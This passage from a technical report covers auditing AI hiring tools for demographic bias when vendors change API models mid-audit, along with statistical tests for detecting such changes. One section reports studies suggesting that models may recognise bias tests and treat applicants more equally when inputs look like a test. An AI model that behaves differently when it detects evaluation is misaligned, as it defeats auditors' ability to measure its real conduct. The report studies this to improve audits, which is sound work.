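The finding may not extend beyond these prompts, because the résumés came from a single field and the prompts typically lacked a detailed job description. Context also doesn't always matter this much. When Gaebler and colleagues changed the school district, GPT-3.5's gaps changed only modestly. But an auditor who tests a bare prompt can't assume that the result will hold for a customer whose prompt describes the company and asks for the best few candidates.

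### When the input looks like a test

A model may also treat people more equally when the input looks like a test of bias. Lukk had 14 models divide $10,000 among people asking for help with rent, medical bills or education. The median model split the money equally every time when the appeals were identical except for names signaling race, but only 2% of the time when the appeals also told different stories. The average difference between white claimants and the other groups rose from $36 to $121.

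Lukk suggests that the models recognized the test, but gives two other possible explanations. The prompts may resemble bias tests in the training data, or the models may split the money equally because that is the right response to identical needs. The models almost never split it equally when the appeals differed only in the cause of the need, so similar wording alone doesn't explain the result.

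Part of the increase from $36 to $121 could be noise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's difference regardless of its direction, so noise alone would put the average above zero even if no model were biased. Answers to varied appeals contain such noise, unlike equal splits. Similarly, Morla and colleagues prove that with six groups and no true disparity, the spread between the highest and lowest group averages is typically about 2.25 times the difference between two repeated runs.

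Vohra and Ravikiran showed each of five models its own earlier request in a new conversation and asked directly what the request had been for, as either an open or a multiple-choice question.

| What the request contained | Called a fairness test, open question | Called a fairness test, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Four identical applications, names signaling different races | 89% | 100% |
| Four identical applications, different hobbies or neighborhoods | 89% | 100% |
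| Four varied applications, names signaling different races | 2% | 70% |
| Four varied applications, no racial contrast | 5% | 74% |

The multiple-choice question exaggerates how often the models recognize a fairness test, because they chose "fairness test" about as often when there was no racial contrast. They seem to infer a test from seeing otherwise identical applications, whatever differs between them. When shown a single application, the models never volunteered that it was a fairness test. This is reassuring for auditors who send each member of a pair in its own conversation, although a model could recognize a test without saying so.

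The same study is among the strongest audits of recent models. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to two open models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, and three proprietary ones: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the models scored Black names 0.047 points higher than white names on a 5-point scale and shortlisted the two groups at rates 0.2 percentage points apart.

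These differences are small, but the prompts were minimal and each domain had only 12 invented profiles. Karvonen and Marks also found almost nothing until they added company details to their prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran's results don't show whether the newer models would react to such details in the same way.

A small gap may also mean that a model isn't evaluating anyone properly. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that some résumé-screening models that seemed relatively unbiased failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. An auditor should therefore include some résumés that are plainly wrong for the job and check that they score lower.

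### The same pairs on different versions

Researchers usually audit a commercial system once, as *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) points out. To isolate the effect of the version, they have to send the same matched pairs to several versions and compare the differences in output within each pair.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports paired tests of 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. The study used 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, with four pairs of invented applicants for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer an applicant a phone interview. A second run compared men with women in 48,048 pairs. The table gives the results for two series of models, with gaps in percentage points.

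| Model | Applicants advanced in the race run | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78% | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |

Of the 14 models, only GPT-3.5 Turbo significantly favored white applicants, and it was also the only one that significantly favored men. The others either had no clear racial gap or favored Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Gao and colleagues conclude that hiring bias reversed between generations of models. The reversal within OpenAI's series is far too large to be chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2023, so its results can't establish how that generation behaved in general.

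GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini are also separate products, so the change between them may be larger than a typical update to one endpoint. They advanced very different shares of applicants, which can change the size of a gap in decisions but would not normally reverse its direction.

Conditions may have changed between the two runs. The open model GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of applicants in the race run and 45% in the gender run, although the job advertisements and prompt were the same. The names are very unlikely to explain such a large difference. The applicant profiles may have differed, or the service hosting the model may have changed its software or settings.

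The gap was much more stable in a test of salary advice. Geiger and colleagues sent 7,600 prompts, 13 times each, to four versions of ChatGPT within 24 hours. Each prompt asked what opening salary to propose for a new graduate joining Google. Half were written as if from the graduate and half as if from the employer, and they varied the graduate's pronouns, university and major.

When the graduate asked, all four versions suggested slightly more for "he" than for "she":

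| Version | Average advantage for "he" |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | $847 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | $783 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | $1,324 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | $809 |

The salaries themselves rose from the oldest version to the newest by many times the gender gap. The pairwise comparisons show an average increase of about $34,000, while the paper's text gives about $20,000. When the employer asked, the differences between "he" and "she" ranged from $551 in favor of women to $331 in favor of men, and none met the paper's strict threshold for significance.

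The typical answer can therefore change a lot between versions without much change in the gap. Gaebler and colleagues' results also suggest some stability, since the OpenAI and Anthropic models they tested mostly favored the same groups across several releases. But an auditor can't assume a gap will persist, given the reversal Gao and colleagues found.

Few studies compare successive versions on identical inputs. None of the audits described here sent the same pairs to one alias before and after the vendor pointed it to a new model.

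### Why the audits disagree

Five audits of GPT-3.5 reached different conclusions:

| Audit | Task and output | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate real teaching applicants from 1 to 5 | Women and minority candidates |
| An and colleagues | Score invented résumés from 0 to 100 | Women did better than men, and Black men did worst |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Score ten adapted résumés | Advantaged groups |
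| Gao and colleagues | Answer yes or no for entry-level jobs | White applicants and men |
| Geiger and colleagues | Suggest a salary in dollars | Men, when the graduate asked |

Some of this disagreement could come from differences in model version, because "GPT-3.5" was the name of several models. Gaebler and colleagues used the January 2024 version, while Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023. In Gao and colleagues' test, the racial gap differed by 2.7 points between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, which is at least as large as the entire gap many audits report. A change of version could therefore explain why two audits found gaps with opposite signs.

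Differences in model version can't account for all of the disagreement. Geiger and colleagues tested the same January 2024 version as Gaebler and colleagues, but the model suggested lower salaries for women in the first audit and gave women higher hiring ratings in the second. Geiger and colleagues also cite two résumé-screening studies of the June 2023 version, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found neither.

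The task is one likely reason that results differ. Lukk describes an audit in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B preferred women when choosing among job candidates but assigned them lower salaries when considering one candidate at a time. In Lukk's own study, models rated Black claimants 0.09 points higher than white ones on a 5-point scale. When ranking claimants side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions below white ones and ranked Black claimants about the same as white ones.

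Vohra and Ravikiran tried and failed to reproduce this reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. When they reran Lukk's original appeals on their five models, the estimates were in the same directions as Lukk's but too imprecise to confirm either effect. The reversal may therefore depend on Lukk's materials, or on the instruction to rank people without ties, which Vohra and Ravikiran left out.

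**The prompt** can create a gap, as the company descriptions did, or remove one. In an exploratory test of two models, Vohra and Ravikiran found that turning on reasoning reduced the advantage for Black names from 0.075 points to 0.009. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that gendered language in a job advertisement may determine which gender benefits, citing a study in which ChatGPT reproduced that language when evaluating candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran also found that, when models ranked candidates, being listed first in the prompt was worth 0.11 positions, at least comparable to the largest effect of race or gender they measured.

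The audits also differ in the names and other cues they used. Geiger and colleagues used pronouns, An and colleagues used names, and Gaebler and colleagues changed names, pronouns and titles together. The sizes of the effects are hard to compare because they are on different scales, such as 0.3 points out of 100, 2 percentage points and $800.

A mistake in an audit's design can also produce a gap. In one check, Vohra and Ravikiran at first found that Black names scored 0.32 points lower than white names under a reworded prompt. Their schedule had accidentally given the Black names weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, rewording the prompt changed the gap by only 0.01 points.

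The existing audits don't allow a reliable estimate of how much of the disagreement comes from differences in model version. To measure this, researchers would need to run several tasks and prompts, with the same names, on successive versions of one model. Lukk comes closest by running three tasks on 14 models, but mainly reports the direction of the gaps for all the models combined.

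## How often APIs change and how to detect it

Vendors announce some updates to the models behind their APIs, but others can be detected only by comparing outputs over time. Before starting, an auditor should therefore estimate how likely an update is during the audit and choose a cheap way to detect one.

### Kinds of update

Updates are easiest to notice when an alias moves to a new model. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to the alias "chat-latest" on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. The longest interval between updates was 62 days, so any 90-day audit of that alias between those dates would have included at least one update.

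A vendor can also change what it serves under a fixed name. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026, and three days later fixed a bug that had degraded their understanding of images. It kept the same names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. An auditor testing the models on face photographs that week would have collected outputs both before and after the fix. OpenAI announced this fix, but a vendor could make a similar change without announcing it, even to a pinned version.

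A company can change a system's behavior by changing its hidden instructions, without changing the model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that in January 2026 the company revised the instructions for GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT to make it more conversational. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with altered instructions. Two were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a faulty update. These examples come from consumer products, but a company that serves a model through an API can add instructions too.

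Many companies sell access to open models they did not develop, and some compress them to save money. The usual method, quantization, stores the model's weights with fewer digits, which slightly changes the probabilities of its outputs. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) examined nine such companies and found that only two disclosed any optimization that alters outputs.

Changes to serving software or hardware can also alter outputs, and they may affect only some requests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's responses in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In a gradual rollout, the vendor deliberately sends a small share of requests to the new version and then increases the share, so for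 a while requests under the same name can reach either version.

### What OpenAI promises about versions

OpenAI calls its pinned versions snapshots. Its *GPT-6 Astra* documentation page describes them as a way to lock in a version so that performance and behavior remain consistent. Its *API Overview* warns that behavior can change between snapshots and recommends using pinned versions and running tests.

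Despite this promise, a fixed name doesn't rule out repairs. The September image fix changed the behavior of two models without changing their names. Older snapshots have dates in their names, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", but the only snapshot OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra is "gpt-6-astra". That name wouldn't show whether OpenAI had replaced the model. Auditors should therefore plan as if an undated name were an alias.

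Pinned versions are also eventually retired. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require faster action. The minimum is three months for specialized variants and image generators, and preview models may get only about two weeks. The actual notice can be shorter than the stated minimum. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027, three months later. After that date, nobody will be able to repeat the published audits of GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's standard API.

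OpenAI's list of available models includes an optional field for a model's shutdown date, which the audit program can check automatically. The date can differ if another company hosts the model. On Microsoft's support forum, the accepted answer to a question from Patel (2026) gives March 31, 2026 as a retirement date on Microsoft's Azure service, while the retirement date in ChatGPT was February 13.

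### How often systems change

The earliest systematic evidence comes from *Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2021), which tested nine commercial services that classify speech, text or faces. It ran each service on four datasets in spring 2020 and again on the same data in spring 2021. Accuracy changed by more than 1 percentage point in 12 of the 36 combinations of service and dataset, which later papers wrongly describe as a third of the APIs. Most of the changes were between 1 and 3 points. The largest, for Google's speech service on one set of spoken digits, exceeded 20 points. IBM's speech service lost 7 points on another set, partly because the newer version more often mistook "four" for "five".

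*HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up, reports that more than 60% of the 63 combinations it covered between 2020 and 2022 shifted. But two tests a year apart can show only that a service changed at least once. Researchers have to test continuously to estimate how often changes occur.

In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 language-model endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. They watched the endpoints for a combined 42.8 years, so the rate was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year.

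If changes arrive independently at a constant rate, the chance of meeting at least one is:

1 − e^(−rate × number of endpoints × years)

| Length of audit | One endpoint | Eight endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.2% | 2% |
| One week | 1.6% | 12% |
| 90 days | 19% | 82% |

A short audit is therefore an effective precaution, particularly for an auditor who compares several vendors.

These percentages are rough guides because providers differed widely. Fireworks, which hosts open models, had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, which would give a 90-day audit a 42% chance of encountering a change. Monitoring found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints, but it covered a combined 6.9 years, so the true rate could still be as high as 0.43 per endpoint per year at 95% confidence, or a 10% chance over 90 days. One of the two changes on Azure affected GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, so a result for a vendor's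 own API may not apply when another company serves the same model.

The sample of endpoints was also unrepresentative. The method works only where the API returns log probabilities, and 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open models.

No provider confirmed any of the suspected changes. Chauvin and colleagues contacted some providers about earlier detections. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. To limit false alarms, the researchers flagged a change only when the log probabilities of the leading tokens moved by more than 1 on average, meaning that a typical token became about 2.7 times more or less probable. The count therefore probably excludes many smaller changes.

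The assumption that endpoints change independently is also doubtful, because a provider that installs new software may change many of them on the same day. If all eight endpoints belong to one provider, the chance of encountering any change is lower than 82%, but a single change could affect all eight. Two of the 37 changes appeared on both a free and a paid endpoint for the same model. An auditor who uses an alias also faces the risk of the vendor's announced updates.

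A later study suggests a higher rate. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and identified lasting changes on eight, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint has a 45% chance of changing during a 90-day audit. These were relatively cheap endpoints, which may change more often than expensive ones. At least one change had been announced publicly. The hosting company Together AI had said it would redirect requests for one Mistral model to a newer, larger one, so programs that still used the old name received answers from a different model.

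### Using check prompts

Identical requests can produce different outputs, so a single different answer to a check prompt does not prove that the API has changed. The auditor has to compare a batch of answers from one period with a batch from another and test whether chance could explain the difference.

The auditor should send check prompts before, during and after the audit, using the same account, region, speed tier and settings as the matched pairs. Otherwise the vendor might route the two kinds of request to different servers. During a one-day audit, a check every few minutes would collect enough answers to compare the morning with the afternoon.

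Some check prompts should resemble the audit's own inputs. When Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested commercial endpoints, coding problems and ordinary instructions revealed more differences than requests to continue a Wikipedia paragraph. A hiring audit could use a few fixed résumés with the usual instructions, alongside the short prompts described below.

Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A test run every hour for a year at the 5% significance level would raise about 440 of them even if nothing changed. A daily test during a 90-day audit would raise four or five. A Bonferroni correction for the 90 tests would lower the significance threshold to about 0.06%.

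### The one-token log-probability test

Where an API returns log probabilities, the test that Chauvin and colleagues used in 2025 is the cheapest. It works as follows:

1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Providers return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. Repeat the request N times in each period.
3. List every token that appears in any of the responses. If a token is missing from one response, assign it the lowest log probability in that response, because its true value can't be higher.
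4. Average each token's log probability within each period.
5. Calculate how far the averages moved.

With n tokens, and with aᵢ and bᵢ as the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later periods, the statistic is:

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Suppose three tokens have average log probabilities of −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 before a certain date and −0.7, −1.0 and −3.5 after it. The absolute differences are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, so their mean, S, is 0.3.

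A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a value that large. A program repeatedly splits the 2N responses at random into two groups of N and recalculates S each time. If only 5 of 10,000 random splits give a value of 0.3 or more, the p-value is 0.05%, and the auditor can conclude that the system changed.

In this example, the probability of the leading token fell from 61% to 50%. A change that large could matter to an audit, but it would not have counted among the 37 because S is below the researchers' cutoff of 1. In their hourly monitoring, they compared each set of 24 responses with the next 24 and flagged a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

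One token is usually enough to detect a change because retraining or compressing a model affects most of its weights, which shifts its probabilities even on unrelated inputs. To measure the test's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models by retraining them slightly, deleting weights or adding noise. They scored each test on a scale from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect separation of changed and unchanged models). The one-token test scored 0.92 and could often detect a single step of retraining. One query an hour would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

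The test can't detect a change that affects only later parts of an answer, such as a setting that makes responses shorter. It can also miss the start of a gradual rollout. If 10% of requests reach a new version whose log probabilities differ by 3 on average, the averages move by only about 0.3. But there is a 92% chance that at least one of 24 requests will reach the new version, so the auditor should plot the individual responses as well as the averages.

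The main limitation is that many APIs don't return log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI also began requiring at least 16 output tokens for requests sent to GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, but not through its own API. This prevents the one-token request, but a slightly more expensive version would still be possible.

### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin use model equality testing to check whether two sets of answers to the same prompts could come from the same distribution. The method needs only the text of the answers. The auditor collects about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts in each period, then compares every answer with the others to the same prompt. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions where they have the same token or character.

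If the system hasn't changed, an answer from March should resemble an answer from April about as much as it resembles another from March. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is:

(average similarity within March) + (average similarity within April) − 2 × (average similarity between March and April)

Suppose two answers from the same month match at 12 of 50 positions on average, but answers from different months match at only 9. The statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the API had not changed, it would be close to zero. The auditor can get a p-value by shuffling the answers between months, as in the one-token test.

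With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed models and models with a hidden watermark in their text. It was much worse at detecting a mild reduction in numerical precision. By comparing characters, which is all that many APIs allow, the test detected every replacement of one model by another except within the Llama family. It detected the switch from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, which resembles an ordinary update, 76% of the time.

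Gao, Liang and Guestrin then compared 31 commercial endpoints with Meta's original Llama models. In summer 2024, 11 of the endpoints produced a different distribution of outputs from the originals, and each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. These results show how faithfully companies served a model at one time, so they don't show how often the endpoints changed. The same test can detect changes by comparing an endpoint with its own earlier answers.

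*AgentProv* (2026) applies the same statistic to the tools a model chooses when it works as an agent. Because each answer is one of a few options, the statistic reduces to the sum of the squared differences between the two samples in how often the model chose each option. An auditor can treat "pass" and "fail" as the options. If the pass rate on one fixed résumé rises from 52% to 60%, the statistic is 0.08² + 0.08², or 0.0128.

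### Inputs on a knife edge

In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues introduced B3IT, a test that also needs only the model's text output but costs far less than comparing long answers. It uses border inputs, for which the model's two most probable first tokens are almost equally likely.

At a low temperature, small changes to a model can greatly affect its answers when two tokens are nearly tied. If the model's internal scores for the two tokens differ by Δ, the ratio of their probabilities at temperature T is e^(Δ/T). With Δ = 0.01, the probabilities are 50.2% and 49.8% at T = 1, but 99.3% and 0.7% at T = 0.002. At the lower temperature, an update that separates two tied scores by just 0.01 can therefore turn an even mixture of answers into the same answer almost every time.

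To find border inputs, the auditor sends many short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeps those whose first output token varies. Rounding and small variations between identical requests create many exact ties between the most likely tokens, although such ties should almost never occur in theory. This method found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

The auditor then sends each border input 50 times to measure how often each token appears. Later checks need only three answers to each of five border inputs. To measure a change, the auditor calculates a distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' old and new shares. If a model used to begin with "Hello" and "Hi" equally often and now always begins with "Hello", the distance is (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5.

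Three answers are too few for a precise estimate, so a single high reading may be due to chance. The researchers counted a change only when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four, so they couldn't flag a change in the first or last four days of the 23-day study. An auditor who uses this rule needs to start checking several days before the audit.

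The test needs a low temperature, which several current models don't let customers set. Border inputs also exist at higher temperatures, but they are less sensitive.

### Tolerating ordinary differences in serving

The tests described so far detect any large enough change in outputs, but sometimes an auditor only wants to know whether a company is serving the model it advertises. Two honest companies may serve the same model with different default temperatures, hidden instructions or penalties for repeated words, so an auditor who strictly compares their outputs could wrongly conclude that one of them is serving a different model.

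*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that allows for such differences. The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model's weights and follows five steps:

1. Send about 200 prompts to the API and collect one answer to each.
2. Use the local copy to calculate how surprising each answer is for that model, in standard deviations from what the model would typically write.
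3. Find the single temperature that brings these scores closest to zero overall. This absorbs a shift that affects all the answers together.
4. Count the answers that still score above 3.
5. Compare the count with a threshold from the local copy, run under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. The threshold is high enough that no configuration exceeds it more than 5% of the time.

The test was designed to catch a company that secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. On 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a different model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same size, the test never detected a 10% share and detected a 25% share only 7% of the time. The API charges for 200 requests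 were below $0.16.

That weakness matters for a paired audit because vendors typically update a model by replacing it with a close relative. The tolerance is also a disadvantage, because new hidden instructions or a different temperature can change how a model treats names. An auditor trying to keep the system constant should count these changes as updates, even if an honest company could make them. The test also can't be used on models whose weights are secret, which include most of those that large vendors sell.

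### Choosing a test

The table compares the four main tests. The first three costs are for hourly checks over a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Test | Access needed | Cost | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token log probabilities | Log probabilities | $0.14 a year | 0.92 on small changes |
| Border inputs | Text and a low temperature | $2.20 a year | 0.90 on small changes |
| Model equality testing | Text | $146 a year | 0.67 on small changes |
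| API-TAIL | Text and the model's weights | Under $0.16 per audit, plus local computing | At least 69% power against 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings |

The sensitivity scores come from two versions of the same benchmark, so small differences between them mean little. Model equality testing scores higher with other settings. At temperature zero, it reached 0.88 for $67 a year, still about 30 times the cost of the border-input test.

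An auditor should use the one-token test if the API returns log probabilities, and border inputs if it doesn't but allows a temperature near zero. GPT-6 Astra does neither, so model equality testing is the practical choice. At GPT-6 Astra's current prices, ten short answers to each of 25 prompts would cost about $0.65, or $58 for a daily check over 90 days. These figures exclude the reasoning the model writes before each answer, which could cost more than the answers.

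### A changed system may have the same gap

None of these tests measures the gap between groups. The probabilities after the letter "x" may shift because the vendor retrained the model or because it bought new processors, and the one-token test can't distinguish the two. Suppose one version passes 52% of résumés with white names and 49.5% with Black names, and the next passes 42% and 39.5%. A test on those outputs could easily detect the 10-point drop, but the gap is 2.5 points in both versions.

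The size of a change also poorly predicts its consequences. Gao, Liang and Guestrin found that the distance between two endpoints' outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their coding accuracy differed. Chen and colleagues found in *HAPI* that differences in accuracy between groups were mostly consistent over time, even though many services changed. One exception was Google's speech service, which became about 20 points more accurate on spoken digits between 2020 and 2021, while the accuracy gap that disadvantaged speakers with non-native accents grew.

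The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the gap stayed the same either. If an update raises the pass rate for white names by 2 points and lowers it for Black names by 2 points, the gap grows by 4 points while the overall pass rate stays the same. An auditor would need about 9,800 independent outputs from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point shift for one group, starting from a pass rate near 50%. A check based on a few hundred outputs would probably miss that shift.

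The one-token test might still detect such an update, because retraining usually affects a model's probabilities on unrelated inputs too. But Chauvin and colleagues found that all the tests they compared had difficulty detecting LoRA, a common and inexpensive form of retraining that adjusts a model by training a small set of added parameters. In one small model, LoRA changed the weights about 250 to 3,000 times less than ordinary retraining with the same number of steps. A vendor could use LoRA to adjust how a model evaluates applicants, and the check prompts might not detect the change.

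## What an update does to the measured gap

An update during an audit can distort the measured gap in two ways. If one group's inputs reach the new version more often than the other's, the measured gap includes part of the overall change in pass rates. If both groups' inputs reach it equally often, the measured gap is an average of the two versions' gaps. Interleaving the two groups' inputs prevents the first distortion but not the second.

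### Two versions with different gaps

Suppose a model passes these shares of two groups' résumés before and after an update:

| | Group A passes | Group B passes | Gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version 1** | 52% | 50% | +2 points |
| **Version 2** | 57% | 58% | −1 point |

If an auditor sends all of group A's résumés before the update and all of group B's after it, the results are 52% for group A and 58% for group B. The measured gap is −6 points, which is not the gap in either version. With 1,000 résumés per group, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, so the auditor would confidently report strong discrimination against group A. Sending group B's résumés first would give 57% for group A and 50% for group B, a gap of +7 points.

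To derive the general rule, let a be the share of group A's inputs that version 1 handles, and b the share of group B's. Let g₁ and g₂ be the two versions' gaps, and let B₁ and B₂ be the rates at which they pass group B. Group A's pass rates are then B₁ + g₁ and B₂ + g₂, so the measured gap is on average:

[a(B₁ + g₁) + (1 − a)(B₂ + g₂)] − [bB₁ + (1 − b)B₂]

= a·g₁ + (1 − a)·g₂ + (a − b)(B₁ − B₂)

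The first two terms of the result are a weighted average of the two gaps. The last term is bias. It equals the difference in the groups' exposure to version 1, multiplied by the change in group B's pass rate. In the example, B₁ − B₂ is −8 points, several times larger than either gap, so even a moderate imbalance matters:

| Schedule | A on version 1 | B on version 1 | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
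| All of A before the update, all of B after | 100% | 0% | −6.0 |
| All of B before the update, all of A after | 0% | 100% | +7.0 |
| More of A than B before the update | 70% | 50% | −0.5 |
| Interleaved, update after 600 of 1,000 pairs | 60% | 60% | +0.8 |
| Interleaved, update after 200 of 1,000 pairs | 20% | 20% | −0.4 |

A larger sample doesn't reduce the bias, because it depends on the shares and not on the number of inputs.

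The bias can reverse the result even if both versions have the same gap. Suppose version 2 passes 60% of group A instead of 57%, so both versions favor group A by 2 points. If version 1 handles 70% of group A's résumés but only 30% of group B's, the measured gap is 2 + 0.4 × (−8), or −1.2 points. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Best of Three Worlds* (2024) describes one in a marketing experiment where an algorithm kept changing how much traffic each message received while response rates also changed. The running averages favored one message, but the daily comparisons favored the other. An audit program could cause the same problem by sending extra inputs for whichever group has fewer usable answers so far.

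### What pairing removes and what it doesn't

Interleaving makes a and b equal or nearly equal, which removes the last term of the formula, so the auditor no longer has to worry that version 2 is more generous to everyone. But pairing can't remove a change in the gap itself, because that change happens inside each pair.

Medical researchers face the same distinction in cross-over trials, in which each patient takes both treatments, one after the other. A patient's condition may change between the two periods whatever the treatment. Trials handle this by randomizing the order of the treatments. But as *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* explains, the design also assumes that the difference between the treatments is the same in both periods. *Steady state trials* writes the model as a general mean plus a treatment effect, a period effect and an interaction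 between them. In the audit example, group A's pass rate on version 2 is:

50 (starting rate) + 2 (group A's advantage) + 8 (shift for both groups) − 3 (interaction) = 57

Pairing cancels the 8 and leaves the 3.

Studies of human employers provide an example of each kind of change. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, callback rates fell for both groups after September 11, 2001, but the racial gap didn't change, so the attacks didn't affect their estimate of it. In *Gender and Racial Discrimination in Hiring Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Chavez, Weisshaar and Cabello-Hutt report that the gap did change. They sent 7,870 résumés for senior accounting jobs, about half before the first stay-at-home orders and half after.

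| Applicants | Callbacks before | Callbacks after |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 20.7% | 20.2% |
| White women | 18.8% | 24.5% |
| Black men | 16.1% | 16.3% |
| Black women | 17.3% | 20.4% |

The gap between white men and white women went from 1.9 points in the men's favor, which chance could explain, to 4.3 points in the women's favor. Pooling the two periods would have given white women an advantage of about 1.3 points, which describes neither period. The gap between white and Black men hardly changed, so an auditor who finds a stable racial gap can't assume that the gender gap is stable too.

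Language models' gaps also change between versions. In tests by Gao and colleagues, the racial gap was +2.12 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and −0.61 points for GPT-4o mini. If a vendor had switched an alias from the first model to the second after 22% of the pairs in an interleaved audit, the two gaps would have canceled out. If the auditor had instead sent all the white names before the switch and the other names after it, the measured gap would have exceeded 40 points, because GPT-3.5 Turbo advanced 91% of applicants and GPT-4o mini only 48%.

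An auditor can't predict from the order of release which way an update will move the gap. In *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026) analyzed 450,000 texts that 15 OpenAI models wrote in response to prompts such as "Women can". In the GPT-2 and GPT-3 generations, texts about men were more positive by 0.03 to 0.10 standard deviations. From GPT-4 on, texts about women were more positive by 0.31 to 0.57 standard deviations. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) examined personas invented by five OpenAI models and found that stereotypes often declined and then returned in later versions. Both studies measured the content of texts rather than decisions about applicants, but neither gives reason to expect that each update will shrink the gap.

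### The auditor's schedule sets the weights

In the interleaved example, the measured gap of +0.8 points is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1). The weights are 60% and 40% only because the vendor released the update after 600 pairs. If the vendor had released it after 333, the average would have been almost zero, and an auditor who didn't know about the update would have found no gap, even though there was one both before and after the update.

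Customers may use the two versions in quite different proportions from the audit. If they sent 10,000 applications to version 1 and 90,000 to version 2, the use-weighted gap would be −0.7 points, in the opposite direction from the audit's result.

Testing more pairs makes the estimate of the average gap more precise, but no more informative about either version. If an auditor tests 10,000 pairs, the system is updated after 6,000, and 9.5% of pairs are discordant, the 95% confidence interval is 0.2 to 1.4 points. This excludes the true gap both before the update (+2 points) and after it (−1 point). The interval is valid for the average over the auditor's schedule, but a reader would probably take it as a range for the system's gap.

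Averaging the sizes of the versions' gaps, regardless of direction, would keep opposite gaps from canceling, as they did in Kline and colleagues' gender results, but random error alone would then produce an apparent gap, as it could have in Lukk's averages. Even if both versions treated the groups equally, the 600 and 400 pairs would give an average gap size of about 1.1 points.

Ceross and Zhu (2026) show in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* that spreading an audit over more periods doesn't fix this. In their example, a model selects people at a 50% rate from both a group of 500 and a group of 2,000. The average size of the measured gap in any one period is 2 points. Averaging over ten periods makes the estimate more stable, but it settles around 2 points rather than zero.

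A clear gap in an interleaved audit means that at least one version had a gap in that direction, whatever the vendor did. If every version had treated the groups equally, every term in the average would have been zero. Finding no gap doesn't mean that every version was fair.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, designed a test that remains valid when the model changes. Applied to matched pairs, it works like this:

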